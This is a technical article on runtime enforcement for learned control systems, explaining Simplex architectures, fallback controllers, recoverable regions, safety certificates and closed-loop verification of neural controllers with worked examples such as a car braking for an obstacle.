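# Verifying controllers in advance for runtime enforcement of learned control systems

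## How runtime enforcement works and what verification in advance means

Runtime enforcement monitors a system while it runs and changes or replaces its outputs so that a stated property keeps holding. Engineers use it when they cannot fully trust the program that controls a physical machine, such as a car, a robot arm or an aircraft. Increasingly, that program is a learned controller, which gets its behaviour from training and is usually a neural network. The enforcement mechanism sits between the learned controller and the machine. In the most common design, it either passes on the learned controller's command or sends one from another, usually simpler, controller.

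An enforcer that only chooses between controllers' commands can't make the machine safer if the substitute command is as dangerous as the original. Someone therefore has to prove that at least one controller will keep the machine safe once that controller takes over. Engineers disagree about which controller that should be, what the proof has to cover, and whether it has to exist before the machine goes into service.

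### The parts of the loop

The plant is the physical system under control and any surroundings that matter. Its state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a car heading straight at a wall, distance and speed are enough. A command is what a controller sends to the actuators, such as a brake pressure or a thrust, and must be within the actuators' limits. The control period is the time between one command and the next, so a controller that updates ten times a second has a control period of 0.1 seconds.

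Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on the field, write the enforcer as a function. It takes the current state and the desired command, and returns the command that actually reaches the plant. Its main job is to keep the state within the safety constraints, and subject to that it should change the desired command as little as possible. Nothing about the inside of the learned controller appears in the function. This is the great attraction of the approach, because the safety proof gets no harder as the learned controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it each time they change that controller. (Hobbs and colleagues add that enforcement does not excuse anyone from having some confidence in the primary controller.)

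The Simplex architecture, the standard design for an enforcer that switches between controllers, has three components. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes what each one does. The high-performance controller may be complex and adaptive, and it doesn't have to provide any guarantees. The high-assurance controller, or fallback, has to stabilise the plant and guarantee safety, though it may perform less well. A decision module monitors the state and the proposed actions and switches between the two controllers. The terminology is inconsistent. "Baseline controller" usually means the fallback, but Hobbs and colleagues also list it among the names for the primary, high-performance controller.

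In a simple version, sensors supply the state in each control period, and the learned controller computes its command. The decision module then uses a model of the plant to predict the state that command would produce by the next period. If the predicted state lies in a set that engineers have already shown to be safe under the fallback, the module sends the learned controller's command; otherwise, it sends the fallback's. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the decision module execute in every control period, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one also removes the protection.

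The unverified controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft went into a dive over Arizona. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which Hobbs and colleagues classify as a Simplex design, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

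### Why proof is hard, and why a check can come too late

An enforcer would be unnecessary if engineers could prove the learned controller safe, but such a proof is often difficult or impossible. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, argue that a system that is still learning cannot be proved safe, even if it is safe, because its future behaviour is unknown and often partly random. This argument applies less to a trained network, which is a fixed function, but the network's size and the difficulty of specifying safety still make verification hard. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report severe problems of both kinds when engineers apply formal verification directly to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks now entering vehicles and robots.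 A safety requirement concerns objects and the distances between them, while a network that reads camera images works on pixels, so it is hard even to write down what the proof should show.

Testing cannot replace verification in advance. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" when its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour, and a billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying.

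An enforcer must act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but no command can stop it in time. An enforcer that intervened only when the next state would break the rule would act too late to prevent the crash. Könighofer and colleagues find this weakness in much of the older work on runtime enforcement, where the enforcer modifies behaviour only once the observed sequence of events would start to violate the specification. This often works for ordinary software, because an enforcer can halt a program just before it opens a forbidden file, but a physical system with momentum takes time to stop.

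The simple Simplex cycle needs to look only one period ahead because it checks whether the car could still stop from the predicted state, not just whether the car has avoided the wall. The set of states from which the car can stop is computed beforehand, and that computation accounts for what happens in later periods. Where nobody can compute this set beforehand, the enforcer has to simulate the recovery manoeuvre while the system is running.

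### The terms that the proofs use

A safety property is a condition that must hold throughout a run, for instance that two aircraft in formation stay more than 30 metres apart. In control engineering it is usually an inequality on the state. It can also involve time, as in one of Könighofer and colleagues' examples, where a second signal must rise within five time steps of the first.

An invariant set is a set of states that the plant, under a given controller, never leaves once inside. A parked car with the brake on is in an invariant set. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot park in the air, so engineers use a safe loiter circle instead. The same states may form an invariant set under one controller but not under another. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that safety in this sense is a property of the controller and plant together and cannot be defined without a controller. A weaker notion, control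 invariance, requires only that some achievable way of controlling the plant would keep it inside the set.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback has been proved to keep the plant safe. In the car example, it contains the combinations of distance and speed from which full braking stops the car before the wall. A weak fallback has a small recoverable region, which leaves the learned controller little room to act before the enforcer intervenes.

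A reachable set contains all the states the plant could be in at a particular time, given uncertainty about its starting state and the disturbances acting on it. For example, a drone's reachable set after three seconds of gusty wind is the patch of air where it might be. Engineers can rarely compute a reachable set exactly, so they compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set touches no obstacle, the drone will not either.

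A certificate is a mathematical function whose checked properties imply safety or stability. Take a weight on a spring with a damper, which loses energy as it swings and so never swings out of control. Hobbs and colleagues give a version that a reader can check by hand. Let x₁ be the position and x₂ the velocity, with x₁ changing at the rate x₂ and x₂ at the rate −x₁ − x₂. The certificate is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

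After the mixed terms cancel, the derivative of V along the motion is −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin, so V never increases. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse inside the square where position and velocity both stay between −1 and 1, so a weight that starts in the ellipse never leaves the square. This proves safety for infinitely many trajectories without simulating any of them. The result is conservative, since some safe states lie outside the ellipse. For complicated plants, such a function is hard to find, and the region it covers may be far smaller than the full safe region.

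### Selecting a command and constructing one

Simplex selects between controllers, so the plant always receives a command that one of them produced. There can be more than two options. The F-16's ground-avoidance system has a single recovery manoeuvre, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine.

Other enforcers construct a new command. The main family in Hobbs and colleagues solves a small optimisation problem in every period to find the command closest to the desired one that satisfies a set of inequalities, which keep the state inside a chosen safe set. Such a filter can ease off the accelerator slightly and earlier, where a switch might brake hard. Switching can also make the command jump back and forth near the boundary, which wears out actuators and annoys passengers. The two methods differ less in how much of the state space they let the system use. When Hobbs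 and colleagues ran two switching algorithms and two filters on the car-and-wall problem, all four kept the car to similar regions, though the filters were slightly more conservative.

A filter can compute a safe command when no controller offers one, but this removes only part of the need for prior proof. The filter's optimisation problem must have a solution in every state the plant can reach, and the usual way to guarantee this is to show that the safe set is control invariant. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large set of this kind the key challenge of the method. One of their filters needs no fallback controller in its basic form, though they still recommend having one in case the solver finds no feasible command. The proof for a filter may therefore concern a set of states and the commands available in it, whereas Simplex needs a proof about a particular controller. Prior proof is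 easier to study in enforcers that select between controllers, because it is clear which controller the proof must be about.

### Three meanings of "verified"

Authors who call a fallback "verified" do not all mean the same thing by it.

Sometimes a controller is called verified because it has a good record in tests or in service. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, presents the Boeing 777 as a model of the Simplex idea. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary one can stabilise. Sha's evidence for the older laws is more than 25 years of use. That is excellent evidence by most standards, but experience can only reveal failures,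 not rule out ones that have yet to happen.

"Verified" can also refer to a proof about single outputs. An engineer might prove that a network's command never exceeds the actuator limits, or that a small change in the input does not change the output much. The limits are easy to guarantee by clamping the output. But a series of commands that are each within the limits can still cause a crash, as when a car accelerates fully at every step until it hits the wall.

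For some tasks, checking each output is enough. Sha imagines a fast sorting program that nobody can verify, paired with a slow one that has been verified. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list without altering its items, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. This check is enough because whether the output is sorted doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. With a physical plant, Sha observes, it may be impossible to determine whether a command is correct, but the command is still safe to execute if the simple controller can stabilise the plant from the resulting state.

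That margin has to come from closed-loop verification, a proof about the controller and plant running together over time. A recoverable region requires the same kind of proof. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes a formally verified safety controller as one without logical or implementation errors. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a program can faithfully implement a braking rule that brakes too late. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that verified properties of a neural network give practical assurance only when someone connects them to the requirements of the whole system. Even a closed-loop proof is about a mathematical model of the plant, so it may not hold for the real plant if the model is inaccurate.

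### From factory upgrades to neural networks

Simplex began as a way to change software without stopping a factory. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant whose line manager refused a proven improvement in yield and quality because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the process down, and the technician who wrote it had left. The usual protection against computer faults is to run copies of the software on several machines and take a majority vote, but this does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the machines, the others outvote them and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. Their solution was to let the versions give different outputs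 and to judge a new one by whether the plant stayed within its specifications. They made a safety controller optional, for plants that do not fail safely by themselves. They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into its software while it was balancing.

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the architecture to a vapour-deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha (2001) summed up the principle as using simplicity to control complexity. Crenshaw (2008) interprets that work as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

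The complex algorithm does not have to be a software upgrade. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) cited unverified machine-learning algorithms as a reason such techniques were becoming more important. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, then built a version for neural controllers, with a ground rover and an artificial pancreas among the test cases. They describe the traditional design as one in which the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to the neural controller, and it retrains the network while the system is in use. Zheng and colleagues now propose a Simplex layer beneath systems that contain foundation models.

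Fallbacks became harder to find when runtime enforcement moved from software upgrades to learned controllers. A factory that installs new control software can fall back on the old software, which has at least kept the plant running. If a network is trained for a task that no earlier controller could perform, there is nothing older to fall back on, and whoever deploys it needs another source of assurance.

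There are four main views about what the proof of safety should cover. In the classical Simplex view, engineers prove the fallback controller and the switch correct before deployment, so that the system stays safe however unreliable the learned controller is. A second view is that engineers should prove every controller safe, including the learned ones, so that safety does not depend on the fallback alone. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) defends a third view, which replaces prior proof of the fallback with a check on each plan when a controller produces it. The fourth view bases the proof on a model of the environment, which a program uses to compute the actions that still leave a way to remain safe.

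## The case for proving the fallback controller and the switch before deployment

A selector returns one of the commands it receives, so its choice is unsafe whenever all of them are. A scheme that only selects can therefore keep a plant safe only if, in every reachable state, at least one command is safe and the selector can identify it. The classical Simplex view offers a simple way to meet this condition.

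### The weakest condition on the candidates

Safety has to hold in the long run, so a candidate counts as safe only if it takes the plant to a state that also has a safe candidate. This definition refers to itself, and the standard way to make it precise is to use the largest set of states that contains no violations and in which every state has at least one candidate whose command keeps the plant in the set. The plant stays safe forever exactly when it starts in this set and the selector always picks a command that keeps it there.

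A system that switches between controllers can be safe even if none of them is safe on its own. For example, a robot in a corridor might have one controller that always drifts left and another that always drifts right. Either would eventually hit a wall, but a selector that alternates between them keeps the robot in the middle. Engineers rarely rely on this effect, because they would have to analyse all the controllers and the selector together. Simplex uses a stronger condition that is much easier to prove. The fallback must be safe from every state in its recoverable region, and the selector must never let the plant leave that region. The selector then only has to check whether each command from the learned controller would take the plant out of the region. If it can't rule that out, it sends the fallback's command instead.

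The selector argument does not require proving every controller safe. Suppose a car's learned controller accelerates at full power in every state. That controller is unsafe, but a car with good brakes and a correct switch would still never hit the wall. There may be other reasons to want proofs about learned controllers.

Even a perfect fallback controller can't keep a system safe if the switch activates it too late. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) studied this problem in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated six-rotor drone whose recovery controller cuts the thrust and opens a parachute. They took the recovery controller as given and trained the switch by trial and error in simulation, with a large penalty for leaving the permitted zone and a smaller one for opening the parachute unnecessarily. Because neural networks are hard to verify, they based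 the switch on a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as velocity, wind and the distance to the edge of the zone. In their experiments, the trained switch did better than a hand-designed one. But a switch that maximises average reward can still let the drone leave the zone occasionally if this avoids enough unnecessary parachute openings, and the designer's choice of penalties determines that trade-off. The switch therefore still needs a safety proof, though its simple form makes one easier to produce.

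### The induction proof

Phan and colleagues state the Simplex conditions compactly. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s when the plant receives command a, and let β(s) be the fallback's command in state s. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states with two properties:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

If the learned controller's command a would make f(s, a) fall outside R, the decision module rejects a and sends β(s) instead. The safety proof is by induction over control periods. It shows that the plant starts in R and that no single period can take it out of R.

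1. The plant starts in a state in R.
2. Suppose that it is still in R after some number of periods, in state s, and that the learned controller proposes a.
3. If f(s, a) is in R, the module may send a, and the next state is in R.
4. If f(s, a) is not in R, the module sends β(s), and the next state is in R by the second property.
5. The next state is in R either way, so the plant is in R in every period. Since R contains no unsafe state, the plant is never in one.

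The argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller computed a. It also works for any smaller set that has both properties, so if engineers can't find the largest such set, the learned controller has less freedom but the system is just as safe.

The proof is short because it rests on several strong premises:

- **A proved fallback.** Step 4 fails if β(s) can lead out of R.
- **A correct decision module.** A wrong inequality in its code could let a dangerous command through at step 3.
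- **A true plant model.** The f in the proof has to describe the real plant. Where the plant is uncertain, engineers can replace f with a set of possible next states and require all of them to lie in R.
- **A correct state estimate.** The module tests the state that the sensors report. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers have access to the full state, and Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, assume trusted estimators that are accurate within bounds.
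- **Timely switching.** The fallback's command has to reach the actuators in the period for which the module selected it.

Phan and colleagues describe three ways to carry out the test in step 3. The module can simulate one step if the model is deterministic, or compute the reachable set for one step if it isn't. It can also shrink R by the largest change in state possible in one period, and switch as soon as the current state leaves the smaller region. This last test needs no prediction, but it rejects harmless commands near the edge of R.

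A real plant also moves between checks, and a proof that considers only its state at each check ignores that movement. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a test that accounts for it by requiring every state reachable during the period between checks to be safe and every state reachable at the end of the period to be recoverable. The plant needs to be recoverable only at the end because that is when the module can next switch.

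The induction allows the learned controller to propose anything, but it assumes that a fault in that controller cannot disable the other parts. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that drawing the two controllers as separate boxes in a diagram doesn't show that they are independent. A safety case has to examine the sensors, power, processors, memory and timing that they share. If the learned controller takes so much processor time that the decision module misses its deadline, it can cause a crash even if no bad command passes the test.

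### A car braking for an obstacle

A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes as hard as it can, which the engineers assume slows the car by 8 m/s every second. A car at speed v that brakes at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so this car needs 25 m. The recoverable region is the set of states in which the distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/16.

The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If the module lets it act for one more period, in the worst case:

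- the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m
- its speed rises to 20.2 m/s
- from that speed it needs 20.2²/16 = 25.50 m to stop.

The switching distance is the sum of the two distances, 27.51 m. If the obstacle is any closer, the module has to brake at once. It can sometimes wait a little longer if it tests the actual command instead of assuming the worst case. When the learned controller commands a constant speed, for example, the threshold is 27.00 m.

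Now suppose the road is wet and the true braking is 6 m/s². The car is just outside 27.51 m, so the module allows one more period of acceleration. It then brakes at 20.2 m/s with 25.50 m to go, exactly as designed. But the car now needs 34.00 m to stop. Its speed at the obstacle is

√(20.2² − 2 × 6 × 25.50) ≈ 10.1 m/s,

or about 36 km/h. The software contains no bug, and the switch was on time. The proof was correct about a car with better brakes. In general, the car hits the obstacle at its initial braking speed times √(1 − true braking/assumed braking), so brakes that are a quarter weaker than assumed leave it with half its speed.

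The other premises matter in the same way. Even with the full 8 m/s² of braking, the car crashes at 6.4 m/s if the module misses a single period while the car accelerates, and at 4 m/s if the distance sensor reads one metre too long. Engineers can add protection by designing for the worst case. If they assume braking of 6 m/s², the switching distance grows to 36.01 m, and the enforcer will step in 8.5 m earlier than necessary on every dry road.

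### Finding the recoverable region

The car's recoverable region can be calculated with school physics. Hobbs and colleagues show, for an equivalent plant, that full braking also gives the largest region any controller could achieve. Most plants are harder, and engineers have to search for a set with the two properties in the proof, which many don't do. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, observe that the original work on Simplex and many recent papers assume a verified fallback and a correct switch. They conclude that anyone who builds a system on those assumptions loses all the guarantees the architecture should provide. This is a fair criticism of the literature, but not of the classical view, which requires the proof that those papers leave out.

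**Lyapunov functions.** For a linear plant under a linear fallback, the state x changes at the rate Ax, where A is a matrix of known numbers. Engineers look for a certificate of the form V = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the origin. V decreases along every trajectory if

AᵀP + PA = −Q

for some matrix Q that makes xᵀQx positive in the same sense. Engineers can choose Q and solve for P. The certificate for the weight on a spring in the previous section comes from this equation, with 0.2 and 2 on the diagonal of Q and zeros elsewhere.

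Every set V ≤ c is then invariant, so it remains only to choose c. For the spring, the ellipse V ≤ 1 covers about 69% of the permitted square. The largest ellipse that fits in the square has c = 1.09 and covers 75%. Actuator limits can require a smaller ellipse. If a motor supplied the spring and damping forces and could exert at most one unit of force, the linear equation would hold only where the sum of position and velocity is between −1 and 1. The largest ellipse in that region has c = 0.62 and covers 43% of the square.

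Engineers can also let a solver choose P. The requirement that AᵀP + PA be negative definite is a linear matrix inequality, in which the unknown entries of P appear only linearly. When rewritten in terms of the inverse of P, the requirement that the ellipsoid fit inside the safety limits is linear too. A standard convex solver can then find the ellipsoid with the largest volume and choose the fallback's gains at the same time. The decision module only has to evaluate one quadratic expression per period. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a fixed ellipsoid remains conservative for nonlinear plants, whose true regions can be lopsided or dented.

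**Barrier certificates.** A Lyapunov function proves that the plant settles down, which is more than safety requires. A barrier certificate is a function h that is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary. Given some smoothness, the region is invariant if h doesn't decrease at the boundary while the fallback is in control. For the car, take h = d − v²/16, where d is the distance to the obstacle. Under braking of 8 m/s², d and v²/16 both shrink at the rate v, so h stays constant and the condition holds. Under braking of 6 m/s², v²/16 shrinks at only 3v/4, so h falls at the rate v/4. The certificate then fails wherever the car is moving, as the crash at 10.1 m/s suggests. When polynomials describe the plant, sum-of-squares optimisation can search for h automatically, though Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high.

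Maderbacher and colleagues give the example of two water tanks connected by a pipe. Neither level may exceed 0.8 m, and if the right-hand level drops below 0.12 m, it must be back at 0.3 m within 30 time units. The fallback opens the inflow when the right-hand level is below 0.35 m and closes it when the left-hand level is above 0.7 m. Starting from a small range of levels in each tank, a program uses reachability analysis to compute all the states that the tanks could reach under the fallback, and checks that none is forbidden. If all the new states lie inside the ones it has already covered, the program has found a fixpoint. The tanks can then reach no other states, so a finite computation proves safety for unlimited time.

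The hard part is reaching a fixpoint, because each computed set is slightly too large and the errors accumulate. Even if the plant's behavior repeats, the computed sets may keep extending beyond the earlier ones, and then the proof covers only the period the program computed. For plants that mix continuous motion with discrete modes, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a bad state is reachable.

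Engineers can reduce this difficulty by starting from a small set that is easy to prove invariant and working outwards. If the fallback safely brings the plant from some state into that set within a few seconds, that state is recoverable too, so a finite calculation is again enough to prove safety for unlimited time. Jäger and colleagues do this for a wheeled robot that follows a path. They first find a core region in which neighbouring trajectories provably converge. They then use Taylor models, which describe a set of states by a polynomial plus an error interval, to find more states from which the fallback reaches the core. They compute these regions at design time, separately for different ranges of the plant's parameters, and at runtime the decision module assembles the region that fits the current situation. The module takes 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth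 of the control period. On the physical robot, the design kept an imitation-trained controller safe. The module can also choose among several verified fallbacks, for instance to recover faster.

If even a small core is hard to extend at design time, engineers can do more of the calculation at runtime, as in Black-Box Simplex.

### Which guarantees depend on the prior proof

Simplex papers promise different things, and the promises need different proofs.

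| Guarantee | Depends on prior proof? | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent safety | Yes | A region with both properties in the induction, and a decision module that keeps the plant in it |
| Safety over a bounded horizon | Yes | Reachable sets under the fallback that contain no unsafe state up to the horizon; no fixpoint needed |
| Recovery within a deadline | Yes | A bound on the fallback's recovery time from every state in which it may take over |
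| Stability | Yes | A Lyapunov function or similar proof that the plant settles under the fallback |
| Safe return of control | Yes | A return condition that holds only where the learned controller's next command stays in the region |
| Transparency | No | The decision module's rule of passing on every command that its test accepts |
| Good performance by the learned controller | No | Training and testing |

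With a bounded horizon, the guarantee lasts only for a fixed time after the fallback takes over. If engineers have proved ten seconds of safety, the plant has ten seconds to land, stop or get help. That is enough time to deploy a parachute, but not enough for an aircraft that has to keep flying.

Maderbacher and colleagues turn a deadline into an ordinary safety property by translating it into an automaton that runs alongside the plant and enters a bad state if the deadline is missed. The reachability calculation then covers elapsed time as well as the water level.

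Stability holds only while the fallback is in control. The learned controller may swing the plant from side to side inside the recoverable region for hours without triggering a switch, so the induction proof does not guarantee passengers a smooth ride.

A switch that always passes on the learned controller's command is transparent, because it never interferes with a safe command, and it needs no proof, but it provides no safety. How often a real decision module rejects safe commands, however, depends on the size of the proved region.

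### Handing control back

A fallback that keeps control permanently is safe but can end the mission. Desai and colleagues define a stricter region inside the safe one. Their fallback must keep a drone in the safe region and bring it to the stricter one, where the decision module can return control.

The stricter region is mainly meant to prevent rapid switching. The induction holds whichever controller was active in the previous period, as long as the module tests every command from the learned controller, including the first one after it regains control. Phan and colleagues therefore say that the choice of return condition doesn't affect safety, provided the condition never holds when the switching condition does.

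The Neural Simplex Architecture offers two conditions for returning control to the neural controller. The decision module can simulate the neural controller for a number of steps and return control if no new switch would occur, or it can wait until the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. A simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s used the distance rule. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 m away after the next step. This threshold allows 0.2 m to brake, 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for gaps between sensors. Control returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover can cover in five control periods.

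Neural Simplex retrains the network while the fallback controller is in charge, so that the network is less likely to repeat its mistake when it regains control. The network keeps proposing commands, but they go to a simulation instead of the plant, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have been unrecoverable. In an experiment with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared this method with training on the corrected commands that a safety mechanism had substituted for bad ones. The networks trained on corrected commands produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties produced none. A network trained behind an enforcer may remain dependent on it if the training signal doesn't show which commands the enforcer rejected.

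For the rover, 456 of 10,000 runs led to a switch, which gave about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone on 1,000 new starting positions. After retraining, the number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Retraining can't replace the fallback, because the retrained network still issued an unrecoverable command in eight runs. *Neural Simplex* gets its safety guarantee from the same induction as the original design, and retraining only reduces how often the system needs the fallback.

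An artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically, was a harder test of the fallback. The fallback can only turn off the pump; it can't remove insulin already given. A state is therefore recoverable only if blood sugar stays above the dangerous level after the pump stops. Phan and colleagues check this by simulating a linear model of the patient, so the guarantee depends on how well the model matches the actual patient.

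According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safe controller in Neural Simplex can help the complex one only with low-level control. The paper's newer design moves the cooperation to perception, where a learned system detects the objects the controllers must avoid.

### Replacing one global proof with contracts

A robot usually has several layers of controllers, such as one that picks the destination, one that steers, and one that sets the wheel speeds. If each has an advanced version and a fallback, a single decision module has to handle every combination of them, which means 1,024 combinations for ten controllers. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) argues against using one Simplex module for a whole distributed robot because this makes the monitors extremely hard to design. Giving each controller its own independent Simplex module doesn't work either, since some properties depend on several controllers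 at once.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* uses contracts, which specify what a component guarantees if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. For example, the planner might guarantee that the battery never runs out, assuming that the steering component can get back to a power station within a certain energy budget. If the steering component guarantees that it can, the two contracts together ensure that the battery never runs out. Engineers can prove each contract separately.

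The paper's example is a rover without a map. When its battery runs low, the planner's fallback orders a return to the last power station, and the steering component's fallback retraces the recorded path. The planner switches when the battery level B satisfies

B ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + (1 + ε)F.

Here E₁ is the most energy the rover can use in one more planning period, E₂ is the energy it needs to turn round, and E₃ is the energy it needs to drive back over the extra ground. F is the energy spent since the last power station, and ε allows for errors in retracing the path. In the simulation, ε was zero and the three fixed terms totalled 5.59 units on a 100-unit battery. The rover turned back with 29.07 units left and reached the station with 0.07 units.

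Another induction proves that the battery always holds more energy than the trip back requires. If the rover stays in return mode, the energy in the battery and the energy needed for the rest of the trip fall together. If it continues its mission, the fixed terms cover the energy for one more period out and back. When it changes from mission to return, it has enough energy for the turn, and then the first case applies. When it changes back to its mission, the switching condition must be false, so the second case applies.

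The two components have to switch together. The advanced steering controller has no guarantee about energy use, so the planner's order to return could not be relied on if that controller kept steering. The planner's decision module therefore sends a direct signal that forces the steering component onto its fallback at the same moment. Switches that were only correct individually would lack this coordination.

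Contracts can also cover deadlines. In a second version, the rover has a map and must visit all its targets within a set time. The planner's fallback visits them one after another, and the steering fallback guarantees a maximum travel time between any two points. The planner switches to its fallback if the rover might end the next period somewhere from which the fallbacks couldn't finish in time.

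Desai and colleagues apply the same idea to a surveillance drone. One module ensures that the planned route avoids obstacles, another keeps the drone close to the route, and a third lands it before the battery runs out. Each module has its own fallback and decision module, and a theorem combines their guarantees. The team tested the system in simulation and on real drones, with untrusted controllers and deliberately inserted bugs.

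Both sets of proofs depend on generous assumptions. The rover's proofs assume that it can stop instantly and that obstacles never move, and its simulation includes no errors in sensing or steering. The drone's proof assumes known, stationary obstacles and no wind. Contracts make a large proof manageable by dividing it into parts, but one part's false assumption about the plant can still invalidate the guarantee for the whole machine.

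## The case for proving the learned controllers themselves

A proved fallback keeps the plant safe however bad the learned controller is, but it can't ensure that the plant does its job well. If the learned controller's commands keep failing the decision module's test, the fallback controls the plant most of the time, and fallbacks are usually cautious. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) put an enforcer around a conventional path-following controller on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car. The car hit an obstacle in all five runs without the enforcer and never crashed with it, but the enforcer overrode the controller 58% of the time on average.

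The second view is that engineers should prove the learned controller safe together with its plant. The enforcer then rarely has to intervene, and the system keeps the performance that the network was trained to provide. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, add that a verified network can run without a monitor, which helps most where there is no obvious fallback. Even a failed proof attempt can reveal unsafe behaviour that a simulator's limitations would hide.

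The fallback may also be a neural network. Clement and colleagues use a linear controller with a limit on its output as their fallback, and they encode it as a small network so that a verification tool can process it. If only a trained controller can do the task, engineers may have to train the fallback too. The classical view then still requires a closed-loop proof about a network.

A safety proof for the learned controller doesn't guarantee that interventions will be rare. Suppose the car in the previous section's example can also steer. At 20 m/s it needs 25 m to stop, but moving 2 m sideways at 8 m/s² takes only 0.71 seconds, during which the car covers about 14 m. A learned controller that always swerves 16 m before the obstacle could be provably safe, but a decision module designed around full braking would still override it at 27 m. To avoid this, engineers can either prove that the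 learned controller keeps the plant inside the fallback's recoverable region, or find an invariant set for the learned controller and have the decision module accept that set as well. However, switching between two controllers that are each proved stable can cause instability, as a later section explains.

### Following a set of states around the loop

A simulation follows one trajectory. Closed-loop verification follows a whole set of states at once, and a very small example shows how. Let the plant be xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, and let the controller be a network with two neurons:

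u = −½ max(0, x) + ½ max(0, −x).

Each "max" is a ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron that passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero. This network computes u = −x/2, so the state halves at every step. A verification tool must prove the plant safe without being given this simplified formula. Suppose the plant starts anywhere between −1 and 1.

1. The tool bounds the network's output over the whole set. Each neuron gives a value between 0 and 1, so u lies between −½ and ½.
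2. It pushes the set through the plant. Adding the two ranges puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5.
3. It repeats both steps from the new set. The range grows by half each time and extends beyond ±57 after ten steps, although the true state has almost reached zero.
4. Because the bounds are too loose, it goes back and splits the starting set at zero. For states between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and u lies between −½ and 0, so the next state lies between −½ and 1. The other half gives −1 to ½.

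After the split, the two results together cover only −1 to 1, the set the tool started with, so the set is invariant and the proof holds for unlimited time.

The first bounds were loose because step 2 combined the largest state with the largest command, and those never occur together. Splitting reduces this error. A tool can also keep the bounds as linear functions of the state instead of plain numbers. For x between 0 and 1, it would then find that u is exactly −x/2 and that the next state lies between 0 and ½.

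Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combine both remedies in a tool called CLIPPER. It handles plants of the form

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + δ(F(xₜ) + Bu(xₜ) + ε),

where δ is the control period, F describes how the plant moves by itself, B describes how commands affect it, and ε is a bounded disturbance. The tool encloses each nonlinear function in F between two linear ones, does the same for every neuron, and combines the results into bounds on the state at each step. If these don't settle the question, it either cuts the set of states in two at some time step or divides one neuron's range of inputs. It picks the cut that it estimates will tighten the bounds most.

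The search ends when every piece passes or when the tool finds a trajectory that breaks the requirement. It can also run out of time or precision, and such an inconclusive result is not evidence that the system is unsafe.

The computation required grows quickly with the number of time steps because the calculation includes the network once per step. A controller with 300 neurons contributes 6,000 over 20 steps, and the tool may have to split any of them.

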